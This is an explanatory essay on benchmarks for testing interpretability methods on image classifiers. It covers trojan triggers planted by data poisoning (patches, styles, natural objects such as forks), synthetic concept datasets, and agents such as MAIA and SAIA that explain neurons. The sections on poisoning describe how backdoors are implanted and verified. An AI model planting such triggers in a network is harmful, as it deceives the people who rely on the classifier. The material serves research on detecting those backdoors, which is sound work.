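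The detector's mistakes may also distort the measured rate if the makers used it to choose the validation pictures too. For example, if a quarter of those pictures contained no fork and the network never labeled them "cicada", the rate on real forks would be about 41% instead of 30.8%.

The rates are also less precise than they look. If forks are as common in the 50,000 validation pictures as in the training set, only about 33 of those pictures contain a detectable fork, which gives the fork rate a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Chance could easily explain the difference between the fork and donut rates, but not the difference between forks and smileys. The four class-universal rates are all multiples of 2%, as they would be if each came from the 50 validation pictures of its source class.

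Even so, 30.8% is a strong effect. An average ImageNet class contains about 0.1% of the pictures, so a fork makes "cicada" roughly 300 times as likely as it would be for a random picture. The fork may also affect many of the other 69% of pictures. The success rate counts only pictures for which "cicada" is the top prediction, so a fork that raises it from two-hundredth place to second counts as a failure. Explanation methods that use class scores could still detect that rise.

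Failing to reveal the fork should probably count against a method somewhat less than failing to reveal the smiley. A network that reacts to fewer than a third of forks may have learned something narrower, such as shiny forks on white plates, and a method could show this accurately without anyone thinking of "fork". But a low success rate doesn't excuse a failure by itself, because the kind of trigger seems to matter more than the strength of the association. In their report on the competition, Casper and colleagues give a rate of only 17.6% for the weakest of the secret trojans, whose trigger was a chair, yet four of the five entries named it correctly. Elephant skin worked on every picture, but Casper told AXRP that no synthesis method had convincing success with any of the styles.

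### Choosing a trigger

Security researchers worry most about triggers that people can't see, such as a faint pattern spread across a few pixels. They usually want to know whether a network contains a trojan, which a detector can determine without revealing the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started for this purpose. One of its two main approaches was to look for statistical anomalies in a network's weights without running the network. The other, trigger inversion, reconstructs the trigger from the network and is closer to feature synthesis. According to the report, trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds.

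Neither of these approaches has to produce something that a person would recognise. The trojan-discovery benchmark is about tools for human oversight, so its triggers have to be visible and nameable. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* (2023) presents this as the difference between its contest for convolutional neural networks (CNNs) and earlier ones such as the Trojan Detection Challenges. Casper told AXRP that the choice was made largely for convenience and left the benchmark somewhat less realistic, since a large patch or a drastic change of style makes a picture look unlike the ones in which real problems occur. He would welcome a benchmark with hidden triggers, but it would need an automatic way to judge whether a synthesised feature matches the trigger. Whether a person recognises a trigger also depends on who that person is. The survey's participants were all English-speaking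 adults, and Casper thought that forks might be harder to spot for people who rarely use them.

A second choice is how strong to make the association. A strong trojan leaves little doubt about the right answer, so a method that misses it has probably failed. But Casper and colleagues warn that trojans tend to be unusually strong, which may make them much easier to find than the bugs engineers face in practice. Weak trojans reduce this problem but make a method's failures harder to interpret. The benchmark includes both, though the weak ones seem to be weak because natural features were difficult to plant, not because anyone planned it.

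Natural features also weaken one argument for trojans as a test. According to *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, trojans usually cannot be found by analysing how a network performs on a readily available dataset. This is true of the smiley, which ordinary photographs do not contain. But if about 33 validation pictures contain a fork, the network should label about 10 of them "cicada" (33 × 0.308). Anyone who looked through the pictures wrongly labelled "cicada" would see several forks and might well guess the trigger without an interpretability tool.

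Casper and colleagues also made sure that no natural-feature trigger was an ImageNet class. If "fork" were a class, relabelling some fork pictures would teach the network two conflicting labels for the same object, and anyone could look for the trigger by going through the list of classes. The rule did not apply to the other kinds of trigger, such as "strawberry" and "jaguar", which are both ImageNet classes. It also allowed triggers closely related to a class. ImageNet has no "apple" class but does have one for Granny Smith apples, so the network may have learned a conflicting label for some of the apples it was supposed to call buckets.

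### Checking what the network learned

A high success rate shows that the network reacts to something in the poisoned pictures, but not necessarily to the intended concept. A pasted square, for example, has sharp, straight edges of a kind that most photographs lack, and a network could learn to associate those edges with "bullfrog" without using the smiley. An explanation method that then displayed a plain square would describe the network correctly but get no credit.

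Casper and colleagues tried to prevent this by blurring the edges of each patch. They also randomly varied the patch's colours, pixel noise and position, so that the network could not rely on an exact shade, exact pixel values or one location. Having several patches in one network probably helps too. If the network reacted only to edges, it could not distinguish the "bullfrog" patch from the "albatross" patch, and the high success rates for both suggest that it uses what is inside the patch.

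That evidence is indirect, but a benchmark maker can test for by-products directly. Each test in the table below uses a picture or a network that lacks the intended cause, so the classifier should rarely predict the target class.

| Test | What frequent predictions of the target class would suggest |
|---|---|
| Give pictures with the smiley to the clean model | Smileys already looked like bullfrogs before the poisoning |
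| Paste in a different picture, blurred in the same way | The network reacts to any patch |
| Restyle pictures with an unrelated texture | The network reacts to traces of the style-transfer program |
| Put the green star on teapots | The network ignores the wallet |
| Paint the fork out of photographs that contain one | The network reacts to plates or tablecloths |

The results can be mixed. If an unrelated patch produced "bullfrog" in 60% of pictures and the smiley in 95.8%, the network would have learned both "patch" and "smiley", and a fair survey would have to accept either answer. For natural features, painting out the fork is especially informative because forks rarely appear alone. The detector selected photographs of meals, and the relabelling taught the network to classify the whole scene, including the plates, as a cicada. Photographs of meals without a visible fork keep their food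 labels, which counteracts this, but only to the extent that the training set contains enough of them.

A related correction is to subtract the rate at which the target class appears without the trigger. In a separate set of experiments in the same paper, on natural pictures used as patches, Casper and colleagues define success this way:

corrected rate = (share assigned to the target class with the patch) − (share assigned to it without the patch)

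For a randomly drawn target such as "bullfrog", the second share is close to zero and the correction hardly matters. It matters more when the pictures already resemble the target class, such as photographs of lakes when the target is "bullfrog".

The clean model is a useful but imperfect comparison. Reese and colleagues report that networks often develop "natural trojans" by learning shortcuts from ordinary data, such as an association between cows and grass. The poisoned network also differs from the original in ways unrelated to the triggers. Its 2.9-point loss in accuracy is about 1,450 additional errors on the 50,000 validation pictures. If each of the eight natural features, including the secret ones, appears in about 33 pictures and changes the label in a third of those, together they explain only about 90 of these errors. Most of the loss is therefore probably a side effect of the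 fine-tuning. A method that searches for trojans by comparing the two networks will also pick up some of these unrelated changes.

When the benchmark came out, people outside the project could not easily check the planting. The host of AXRP asked where he could look through the poisoned pictures to see whether they looked like jellybeans or contained forks. Casper replied that the poisoning code was not public because the choice of object detector would have given competitors a strong hint about the secret triggers. He offered to send the code to anyone who agreed not to compete.

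## Making images whose concepts are known

A trojan has a known answer because the benchmark's makers decide what the network learns. They can also get a known answer by drawing, editing or assembling every picture themselves, because they then know which concepts each one contains without relying on an object detector that makes mistakes.

Researchers can know which concepts an image contains without knowing which ones a classifier uses. If they add a fork to half of a set of meal photographs, for example, an ordinary food classifier might ignore the forks, and an explanation that left them out would then be correct. To test explanations of a classifier's decisions, researchers also need to link a concept's presence in the image to the classifier's use of it, and they have tried several ways of doing this.

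### Captions of varying reliability

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the paper on testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), describes an early attempt. The researchers collected photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each one. In one version of the dataset, the caption always named the right class. In other versions, each caption had a probability p of being a random word instead, such as "rabbit". The researchers trained four networks, each on a version with a different p.

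A network can classify such pictures by the caption, by the object, or by both. To find out which, the researchers tested each network on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, they concluded that the network used the object. They call this an approximated ground truth. It is only approximate because a network that classifies accurately without captions may still use them when they are present.

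The cab results show why this step was necessary. Accuracy on cabs without captions was high at every noise level, even at p = 0, where the captions were perfectly reliable and a network could have learned the captions and ignored the car. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable. Knowing how the pictures were made would not have been enough to predict this difference.

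The researchers then computed a score for each concept and class:

TCAV score = (pictures of the class whose class score rises when the activations move slightly along the concept's vector) / (all pictures of the class)

They learned the caption vector from pictures in which they had shuffled every pixel outside the caption, and the object vector from ordinary pictures of the class. Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so they repeated the procedure with different random comparison pictures, typically 500 times, and discarded concepts whose scores did not differ significantly from 0.5. The scores matched the accuracy test. The object concept scored high for cabs in all four networks, and for cucumbers its score rose with the noise. But the formula counts only whether a class score rises, so a concept with a tiny but consistent influence can score 1.

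To test saliency maps, the researchers recruited 50 online workers. Each worker saw pictures with saliency maps from a single network and rated how important the object and the caption were to that network. Their ratings identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Workers were also about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

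The comparison between the methods is uneven, because the workers had to interpret bright pixels, while the researchers themselves compared the TCAV scores with the accuracies. A fairer experiment would have shown TCAV scores to a second group of workers. Still, the result for saliency maps doesn't depend on this comparison, and it is poor for a choice between only two concepts.

### Objects pasted into scenes

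Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a larger test called BAM. They cut ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, out of photographs and pasted them into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of the 100 combinations has 1,000 pictures, so neither the object nor the scene helps predict the other. They trained one network to classify the objects and another to classify the scenes.

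Yang and Kim claim only that a dog matters more to the object classifier than to the scene classifier, not that they know exactly how important it is to either. They checked this by removing one component at a time. With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy.

| Test pictures | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
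| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

A good explanation method should therefore assign much more importance to the dog in the object classifier than in the scene classifier. This difference in importance is called the model contrast score. TCAV scored highest, closely followed by GradCAM, a saliency method that produces a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Been Kim, one of the paper's two authors, had also led the work on TCAV, but the test's logic does not obviously favour that method.

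A second set of ten scene classifiers varies how useful a dog is as a clue to the scene. The first network was trained on images with dogs only in bamboo forests, the second on images with dogs in two kinds of scene, and so on up to all ten. Yang and Kim removed the dogs and measured how much worse each network became at recognising bamboo forests. Accuracy fell from 97% to 78% in the first network and from 95% to 93% in the last. They describe a general decline in the dog's importance, but the change looks more like a step. Accuracy drops by 14 to 21 percentage points in the networks with dogs in at most six kinds of scene, and by no more than 2 points in the rest. TCAV and GradCAM followed this series most closely, though a method could do well here just by separating the networks with large drops from those with small ones. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the scrambling test of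 Adebayo and colleagues, also failed this one, because its maps showed the dog's edges almost unchanged in all ten networks.

Two further scores require only one network. The first counts how often a saliency map gives a region less importance after a dog is pasted over it, as it should in a scene classifier. GradCAM and plain gradients did best. For the second, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until it barely affected any of the network's outputs, though it still looked like a dog. Most saliency methods marked the region as much more important than before in over 80% of pictures. The exceptions were GradCAM and plain gradients. Neither test works for TCAV, because it scores whole classes instead of single pictures.

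Yang and Kim concede that success on pasted objects does not guarantee success on natural photographs. They argue that the test is useful as a low-effort first check, since a method that fails an easy case will probably fail harder ones.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) object in *Explaining Explainability* that natural photographs make it hard to establish how concepts relate to the predictions. They argue that the benchmark can show whether a network represents a concept, but not whether the network uses it. That seems too harsh for whole objects, because removing them reduces the object classifier to guessing. The objection is fair for anything finer than a whole object, since the classifier might recognise dogs by their fur, their legs, or even the way pasting cuts off the background at their outline.

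Nicolson and colleagues' dataset, Elements, consists of simple drawn shapes with controlled properties, including colour, brightness, size, texture and position. Researchers choose how these properties define the classes. For example, if they give every combination of shape and texture its own class, a network must use both to be accurate. Researchers can also use their control over the pictures to find concept activation vectors with misleading labels. A vector that Nicolson and colleagues learned from pictures with stripes only on the left could represent "stripes on the left" instead of "stripes". A vector can also mix two concepts, such as "striped" and "red", in which case the TCAV score for stripes includes some of the effect of red.

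### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) contains 50 imaginary bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail. A program can redraw any picture without one of these parts, and the resulting fall in the class score serves as the part's true importance. The training set also includes birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak resembles the training images more than a photograph with a grey hole would.

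Removing a part from an image directly measures whether the network uses it, but can understate that use when another part is sufficient. For example, if a species' beak and tail are each unique to it, a network may use both, yet removing only one could change the score very little. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes a simplified network that processes each part separately.

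In tests of 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, many methods identified the important parts fairly well, but none was good at ranking them by importance. This could mean that the methods are inaccurate, or that a single number per part is too simple a description of what the network does.

*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) uses a variant that avoids the problem of interchangeable parts. Each of its ten classes is defined by exactly one part, and the other parts vary at random. A network can then be accurate only by using the defining part, so the researchers have a clear answer to check concept activation vectors against.

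### Separating the objects in a collage

Tests for sparse autoencoders usually start with a more basic question, whether the units correspond to separate concepts at all. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) built twelve datasets of collages. Each collage contains four different objects from its dataset's fixed set of 9 to 20, such as kinds of gem. The researchers ran 2,000 collages per dataset through a vision network and trained an autoencoder on the activations, with as many units as there were objects. Ideally, each object would get its own unit.

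For each object, the score is the accuracy of the best available rule of the form "the object is present if this unit exceeds this threshold":

accuracy(object) = highest share of pictures, over all units and thresholds, for which the rule is right

The table shows average accuracies for activations from two vision networks. TopK is a common type of sparse autoencoder that keeps only a fixed number of units active. The archetypal autoencoder, which the researchers developed, requires each unit's pattern to be a weighted average of real activations, which also makes the units more consistent across training runs.

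| Method | DINOv2 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | 76.8% | 76.2% |
| TopK autoencoder | 81.4% | 81.5% |
| Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation | 83.0% | 83.3% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 94.8% | 96.3% |

The lower figures are not far above what a unit would score by always predicting that its object is absent, as it would if its threshold were too high to exceed. If a set contains nine objects and each is equally common, any one of them is missing from five ninths of the collages, so this rule is right 56% of the time. With 20 objects, it is right 80% of the time. If there is one dataset for each size from 9 to 20, the rule averages about 71%. Ordinary sparse autoencoders were only about 10 points better, while the archetypal version closed most of the remaining gap to 100%.

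Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that the collages lack visual richness and so may be unsuitable for evaluating larger autoencoders. A photograph of a street contains hundreds of things at different scales, many of them overlapping. Nobody knows the number of concepts, so nobody can set the number of units to match it.

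The collages also don't test whether a classifier uses the concepts, since no classifier has to decide anything about the gems. Fel and colleagues test this separately. For each class, they find the autoencoder unit whose pattern is closest in direction to the class's last-layer weights, then average this similarity over all classes. On ResNet-50, the archetypal autoencoder scored 0.59 to 0.61 depending on its size, and the TopK version scored 0.23 to 0.33.

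A unit that points along w(k) matters to the class score, but perfect similarity could be a disadvantage for finding faults. In the idealised cicada classifier, both wings and forks raise the cicada score, so a unit that matched w(cicada) exactly would respond to both. It would get the highest possible similarity score, but its response wouldn't distinguish forks from wings.

### Pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute

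Ordinary photographs are visually rich, and their concepts are known if people have labelled what is in them. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder without labels, then searched for units that matched the labelled objects in ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes. For 26% of the object classes, at least one unit met their threshold for a match, compared with 8% for the best of three older methods.

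Such a match is only a correlation. If every fork in a test set lies beside a plate, a unit that seems to respond to forks may be responding to plates. Comparing its response to a photograph with its response to a copy in which only the fork has been removed would show which of the two it responds to.

Klotz and colleagues made such copies with Flux2, an image generator that can edit an existing picture. Their first dataset, synCUB, starts from photographs of birds in which people have labelled attributes such as leg colour and breast pattern. The generator receives a photograph to edit, a reference photograph that shows the desired attribute, and instructions to preserve the bird, its pose and the background. It might, for example, turn a solid breast into a spotted one. The second dataset, synCOCO, starts from everyday scenes with several objects. For this dataset the generator only removes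 objects, because inserting them often produced implausible scenes.

Image generators do not reliably follow such instructions, so the researchers trained a classifier to flag doubtful edits. Human reviewers still rejected 903 of the 2,504 synCOCO pairs that passed this check, mostly because part of the object was still there. The final set therefore contains only pairs that people inspected, including some that the classifier had flagged. Of the 9,000 generated pairs, 2,534 remain, covering 79 kinds of object.

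Reviewers checked the bird dataset less thoroughly, inspecting only the flagged pairs. It contains 2,933 of the original 3,063 pairs and covers 43 attributes. In a later blind check of 150 unflagged pairs, reviewers rejected 10.7%, so roughly one in ten of the uninspected pairs may contain a faulty edit.

### Matching units to attributes

To use the pairs, the researchers first need to know which units are supposed to stand for which attribute. They determine this from the original, unedited photographs. A unit counts as active in a photograph if its value is above zero, and they compare the photographs in which it is active with those that people have labelled with the attribute. The measure is the F1 score:

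F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A hit is a photograph that has the attribute and activates the unit. A false alarm activates the unit but lacks the attribute, and a miss has the attribute but doesn't activate the unit.

The simplest procedure picks the unit with the highest F1 for each attribute. It does badly if the autoencoder has split a concept across several units. In an invented example, there are eight photographs, of which the first four contain a fork. One unit responds to forks seen from above, another to forks seen from the side, and a third to plates. F0.5 is a variant of F1 that penalises false alarms more heavily than misses:

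F0.5 = 1.25 × hits / (1.25 × hits + 0.25 × misses + false alarms)

| Unit | Active in photographs | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork from above | 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Fork from the side | 3, 4 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Plate | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Fork from above OR from the side | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 |

A search for the single best F1 would choose the plate. The two fork units together match the attribute perfectly under logical OR, which counts the group as active whenever at least one of them is. Logical AND would give an F1 of 0, because it requires both to be active at once, which never happens here.

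Klotz and colleagues build such groups with a procedure they call fully-binary matching pursuit. In the example it works as follows.

1. Choose the unit with the highest F0.5. The two fork units tie, so suppose that the procedure takes "fork from above".
2. Set aside the forks that this unit has covered, in photographs 1 and 2.
3. Choose the unit that best matches the remaining forks, in photographs 3 and 4. "Fork from the side" matches them perfectly, while the plate unit has four false alarms.
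4. Combine the chosen units by OR and stop as soon as another unit no longer improves the F1, or when the group reaches a maximum size, normally three.

If the first step used F1 instead, it would choose the plate. The plate covers all four forks, so the procedure would stop there with a score of 0.80. The researchers observed a similar pattern on the bird photographs, where selection by F1 started well but stalled early. They recommend F0.5 for this reason. (Their formula for the overall score prints AND, but the algorithm and the score for edited pictures both use OR.)

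The matching score is the average F1 over all attributes. Larger autoencoders have an advantage because, with thousands of units to choose from, some will match an attribute by luck. The researchers correct for this by subtracting the score of an autoencoder of the same size with random weights.

Groups of units did better than single units for every type of autoencoder tested. Choosing the units one after another also matters. On the everyday scenes, for one type of autoencoder with 256 units, this procedure gave a corrected score of 0.34, compared with 0.08 for taking the ten units with the highest individual F1. With 2,048 units, the scores were 0.40 and 0.16. Even the best groups did much worse than a classifier trained directly on the labels, so the units fail to isolate much of the information about the attributes in the vision network's activations.

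Some of the apparent failures are labeling errors. The photographs that most strongly activated one group matched to "striped breast" did show stripes, but not all of them carried the label. Other failures are real, such as a unit matched to "sports ball" that was most active in four tennis pictures, one of which showed no ball.

### The TAPAScore

The edited pairs can expose an error like the one about tennis. A unit that responds to the ball should switch off when the edit removes the ball, while a unit that responds to the court and the players should stay on. The targeted attribute perturbation alignment score (TAPAScore) measures how a unit responds to such edits.

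For each pair, the researchers look at the group of units matched to the attribute that the edit added, and at the group matched to the attribute that it removed. A group's response is +1 if it switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if nothing changes. Averaging over all pairs gives the score:

TAPAScore = (average response to added attributes) − (average response to removed attributes)

Suppose ten edits each turn a solid breast into a spotted one. The group for "spotted" switches on in six pairs and off in one, an average of 0.5. The group for "solid" switches off in four and on in one, an average of −0.3. The TAPAScore is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8, out of a maximum of 2. For synCOCO, where the edits only remove objects, the researchers set the first term to zero, so the maximum is 1 and scores on the two datasets are not directly comparable.

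A group could score well even if it also reacted to changes unrelated to its attribute. Klotz and colleagues therefore counted how often groups changed state when their attribute had not been edited. This happened in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. They call this drift low, which is generous for synCUB's bird images. Random switching should not inflate the TAPAScore much, because switching on and switching off cancel out in the averages. But the drift suggests that the units, the edits or both are less precise than the phrase "differ in exactly one attribute" implies.

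### Untrained autoencoders and the number of units

The researchers also ran a version of the scrambling test, comparing trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations to see which measures differed between them. The matching score was clearly lower for the untrained autoencoder and the random activations, and the TAPAScore fell to nearly zero for both.

Three existing measures did worse. The monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the pictures that activate a unit are to one another, hardly distinguished the three conditions. A second, which trains a predictor to link units to attributes, failed on the birds but not on the everyday scenes. The third measures whether pictures that are close together in the original activations stay close in the units, and it rated the untrained autoencoder above the trained ones.

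This is strong evidence against using any of the three to show that an autoencoder has found human concepts, but weaker evidence that they are bad measures. The first two were designed for individual units, and Klotz and colleagues averaged them over all units, which they acknowledge is only a proxy. The third result may even be correct, since random weights can preserve distances between pictures quite well. An untrained autoencoder still receives the activations of a fully trained vision network, and these have structure it can preserve.

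The researchers varied the number of units from 128 to 4,096. Their main practical finding was that adding units often improved the match with the labels but eventually made the response to edits worse. This was clearest for the TopK autoencoder trained on CLIP's activations for the bird photographs. Its matching score rose up to 2,048 units, while its TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, matching scores levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 units, and beyond that the TAPAScore fell for two of the four types of autoencoder. The third type's score fell only at 4,096 units. The fourth type's score kept improving up to 2,048 units, though its scores were lower overall.

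Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate sizes offer the best compromise. This advice is reasonable for autoencoders trained on CLIP activations but may not apply much beyond them. With DINOv2 activations, the decline was much milder, and one type of autoencoder had its highest TAPAScores on the birds at the largest sizes. Overfitting may also explain part of the decline. On the bird photographs, two types of autoencoder became worse at reconstructing unseen activations as they grew, which suggests the dataset was too small for them. With more photographs, the best size might be larger.

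On the birds, autoencoders with higher matching scores also tended to have higher TAPAScores. On the everyday scenes, the correlation between the two scores was close to zero for groups of units and negative for single units. A good match with labelled photographs is therefore not enough to show that a unit responds to the labelled thing.

The TAPAScore shows whether a unit responds to a concept, but its calculation doesn't use class scores. A unit for spotted breasts could therefore score perfectly even if a bird classifier built on the same activations ignored breasts. Klotz and colleagues suggest changing the matched units directly and observing how a classifier's predictions change. A simpler check would be to run a classifier on both images in each edited pair and record how much its class scores change. If the scores hardly changed when the spots appeared, an explanation that cited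 the spots would be wrong, however reliably the unit detected them.

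## Building a classifier whose rule is known

Even after planting a concept, benchmark makers have to check what the network has learned. Some researchers avoid this by not training a classifier at all. They connect existing detectors with a few lines of code, which contain the rule that an explanation should recover.

### Synthetic neurons

In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) used this approach to test MAIA, an agent built on a language model that also accepts images. MAIA investigates a neuron by writing short programs that generate pictures, edit them and record the neuron's activation. It then describes in words what activates the neuron. To compare these descriptions with known answers, the researchers built 85 synthetic neurons. They followed the example of FIND, a benchmark of functions that, according to MIT's *AI agents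 help explain other AI systems*, mimic components of real networks.

Each synthetic neuron has a text label such as "stripes". Grounding DINO, a network that finds things in an image from a text description, searches for the labelled concept, and its confidence is the neuron's activation. About half of the neurons respond to a single concept. Others respond to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, or to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

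Even a rule written in code can differ from its label. If a picture contains both concepts of an either-or neuron, the code returns the average of the two confidences. Suppose a train alone gives an activation of 0.8. Adding a guitar that Grounding DINO detects with a confidence of 0.4 lowers the activation to 0.6. An agent that tried this edit might report that guitars suppress the neuron. This report would be true of the code but would not match the label "trains or instruments".

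Online workers scored the descriptions by choosing which of two better matched the true label. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of trials, and human experts' descriptions to MILAN's in 83%. They preferred MAIA's to the experts' in 53%, which is close to a tie. The experts described only a quarter of the neurons, about 21, so with ten workers per comparison there were about 210 judgements. That gives a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points, far more than the margin of 0.1 points stated in the paper.

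The method only works for concepts that Grounding DINO can find, which Rott Shaham and colleagues checked by hand. They note that their detectors cannot imitate real neurons that respond to edges or to the spoke-like pattern that flower petals share with bicycle wheels.

### A bird detector that prefers beaches

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to whole classifiers. Each of its 130 models gives a picture a single score for one kind of object and relies on an attribute that should not matter. For example, one model detects birds but responds fully only to birds on beaches.

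The model has two parts. An object detector O looks for a bird and returns a confidence, and an attribute detector A decides whether the setting is a beach. The code then computes the score as follows:

- no bird: score = a random number between 0 and 0.1
- bird and beach: score = O
- bird but no beach: score = (1 − α) × O

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the reliance. The paper calls α a multiplication factor, which suggests α × O for the last case, but that conflicts with its statement that a higher α means stronger reliance. The poster by Li and colleagues gives the formula as (1 − α) × O. The results support the poster's formula, since the attributes were easier to find at α = 0.9 than at 0.5.

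Suppose O gives a photograph of a gull a confidence of 0.80, and the confidence stays the same when an editing program puts the gull in a forest.

| Picture | Score at α = 0.5 | Score at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gull on a beach | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Same gull in a forest | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Beach without a bird | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |

Under the other reading, the gull in the forest would score 0.72 at α = 0.9, which is hardly any reliance at all.

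At α = 0.9, a bird away from the beach can never score above 0.1, because O never exceeds 1. Its score therefore falls in the same range as that of a picture with no bird. This model in effect detects birds on beaches, whereas α = 0.5 is closer to what people usually mean by a bias. The bias at α = 0.5 is also harder to diagnose, because a sharp photograph of a robin in a forest, with a confidence of 0.95, would score 0.475, higher than a distant gull on a beach with a confidence of 0.45.

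Every model uses Grounding DINO as its object detector. For most attributes, the second detector is SigLIP, which, like CLIP, measures how well an image matches a text. For a person's age or gender, the second detector is FairFace, which estimates both from faces. The 18 kinds of attribute are five colours, two materials, six settings, two age groups, two genders and a mixed group of object states. The table counts the 131 models listed in the paper's appendix, one more than the stated total.

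| What the model relies on | Example | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Red bus | 25 |
| Material | Ceramic vase | 6 |
| Setting | Dog in a kitchen | 33 |
| State of the object | Keyboard on which someone is typing | 7 |
| Age or gender, following a stereotype | Apron on a woman | 30 |
| Age or gender, against the stereotype | Apron on a man | 30 |

The last group guards against guessing. A language model asked about a biased apron detector might answer "women" without running any experiments, and it would be right if the detector had the stereotypical bias.

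### An agent that checks its own answer

Li and colleagues built the benchmark to test their agent, SAIA, which extends MAIA. SAIA is given the object the model detects and can get a score for any picture, but it has no access to the code. It proposes an attribute, tests it on generated and edited pictures, and settles on a description.

SAIA then checks this description. A separate language model writes twenty prompts for pictures. If the description is right, ten of the pictures should score high and ten should score low. All twenty contain the object, but only the first ten have the attribute. An image generator produces the pictures, and the model under study scores them. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, SAIA looks for another explanation and starts a new round, up to ten in total. Most runs stop after two to four rounds.

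In an example on the poster, SAIA first concluded that a suit detector relied on corporate settings. But some pictures of offices scored low, and some without offices scored high. After further experiments, it changed its conclusion to "a man wearing the suit", and the scores of pictures that did and didn't match this description were clearly different.

### Predictiveness and a language model's choice

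The benchmark's main measure, the predictiveness score, also uses ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low. A threshold divides the model's actual scores into high and low:

predictiveness = (pictures whose actual response matches the prediction) / 20

Suppose an agent describes the bird detector as relying on "water in the background". Of the ten pictures that should score high under this description, six show beaches and four show mountain lakes. The other ten show birds in fields and forests. If the threshold is 0.5 and α is 0.9, the six beach pictures score high and the other fourteen score low. The description is correct for 16 of the 20 pictures, so its predictiveness is 0.8.

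The measure resembles CoSy by Kopf and colleagues, but here the comparison pictures also contain the object, so a description can't score well just by mentioning birds. The score still depends heavily on the prompts. For example, a description that is too narrow, such as "beaches at sunset", loses points only if some of the pictures that should score low show beaches at other times of day.

One picture changes the score by 0.05, so a single model's result is imprecise. Averages over 130 models are much steadier.

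For the second measure, GPT-4 reads the true description and two candidates, one from SAIA and one from a rival method, and chooses the candidate closer in meaning to the true description. It makes each comparison ten times, which reduces random variation. This repetition would not remove the kind of order effect that Karadag and colleagues found unless the order of the descriptions also changed.

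Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three other methods. The first, in the style of MILAN, describes the highest-scoring pictures without running experiments. The second, an agent in the style of MAIA, runs experiments but does not check its conclusion. The third runs ten such agents independently and keeps the description with the highest predictiveness.

SAIA's average predictiveness rose over the rounds and ended above that of all three rivals, at both α = 0.5 and α = 0.9. It was lower for models that go against a stereotype than for those that follow one, but it rose for both. GPT-4's preferences were less decisive. It chose SAIA's description in 59% to 62% of comparisons at α = 0.9, depending on the rival, and less often at α = 0.5. One would expect a rate of 60% if SAIA's description were clearly better in a fifth of cases and GPT-4 chose at random in the rest.

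The researchers also calculated the predictiveness of the true descriptions, as an upper bound. This is useful because even a perfect description can fail to predict some of the twenty responses, for instance when the generator draws the wrong thing or when a robin in a forest outscores a distant gull. SAIA's averages approached this bound, though a description could exceed it. If SigLIP mistook deserts for beaches, for example, "sandy ground" would predict the scores better than the official answer, "beach".

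### Two attributes at once

Li and colleagues built ten further models that each rely on two attributes. Five require both attributes for a full score. For example, one detects benches and gives a full score only if the bench is wooden and stands on a beach. The other five use the same pairs but require only one of the two attributes.

| Rule | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
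| AND | SAIA | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| AND | MAIA-style | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| OR | SAIA | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| OR | MAIA-style | 0% | 40% | 60% |

Each row covers only five models, so SAIA's 80% and 20% represent four models and one model. If the two rules were equally difficult, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five.

OR is nevertheless likely to be harder. Suppose an agent starts with a picture of a wooden bench on a beach and changes one thing at a time. Under the AND rule, turning the wood into metal lowers the score, and so does moving the bench to a park. Under the OR rule, neither change affects the score, because the remaining attribute is sufficient. The agent would have to change both at once to see the score fall. Part removal in FunnyBirds has the same problem.

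The researchers suggest that SAIA stops looking once it has found one attribute. That could explain why it found only one of the two attributes for one OR model, but not why it found neither for three others. For the bench, SAIA reported a bias towards "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Such benches are often wooden, so it had found something that often accompanies the real attribute.

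### How far to trust the scores

SAIA checks its descriptions with almost the same test used to evaluate it. Both use ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low, and SAIA revises its description until the two groups' scores separate. If it never reaches its threshold, it returns the description that did best on its own check. Some rise in predictiveness over the rounds therefore follows from the design.

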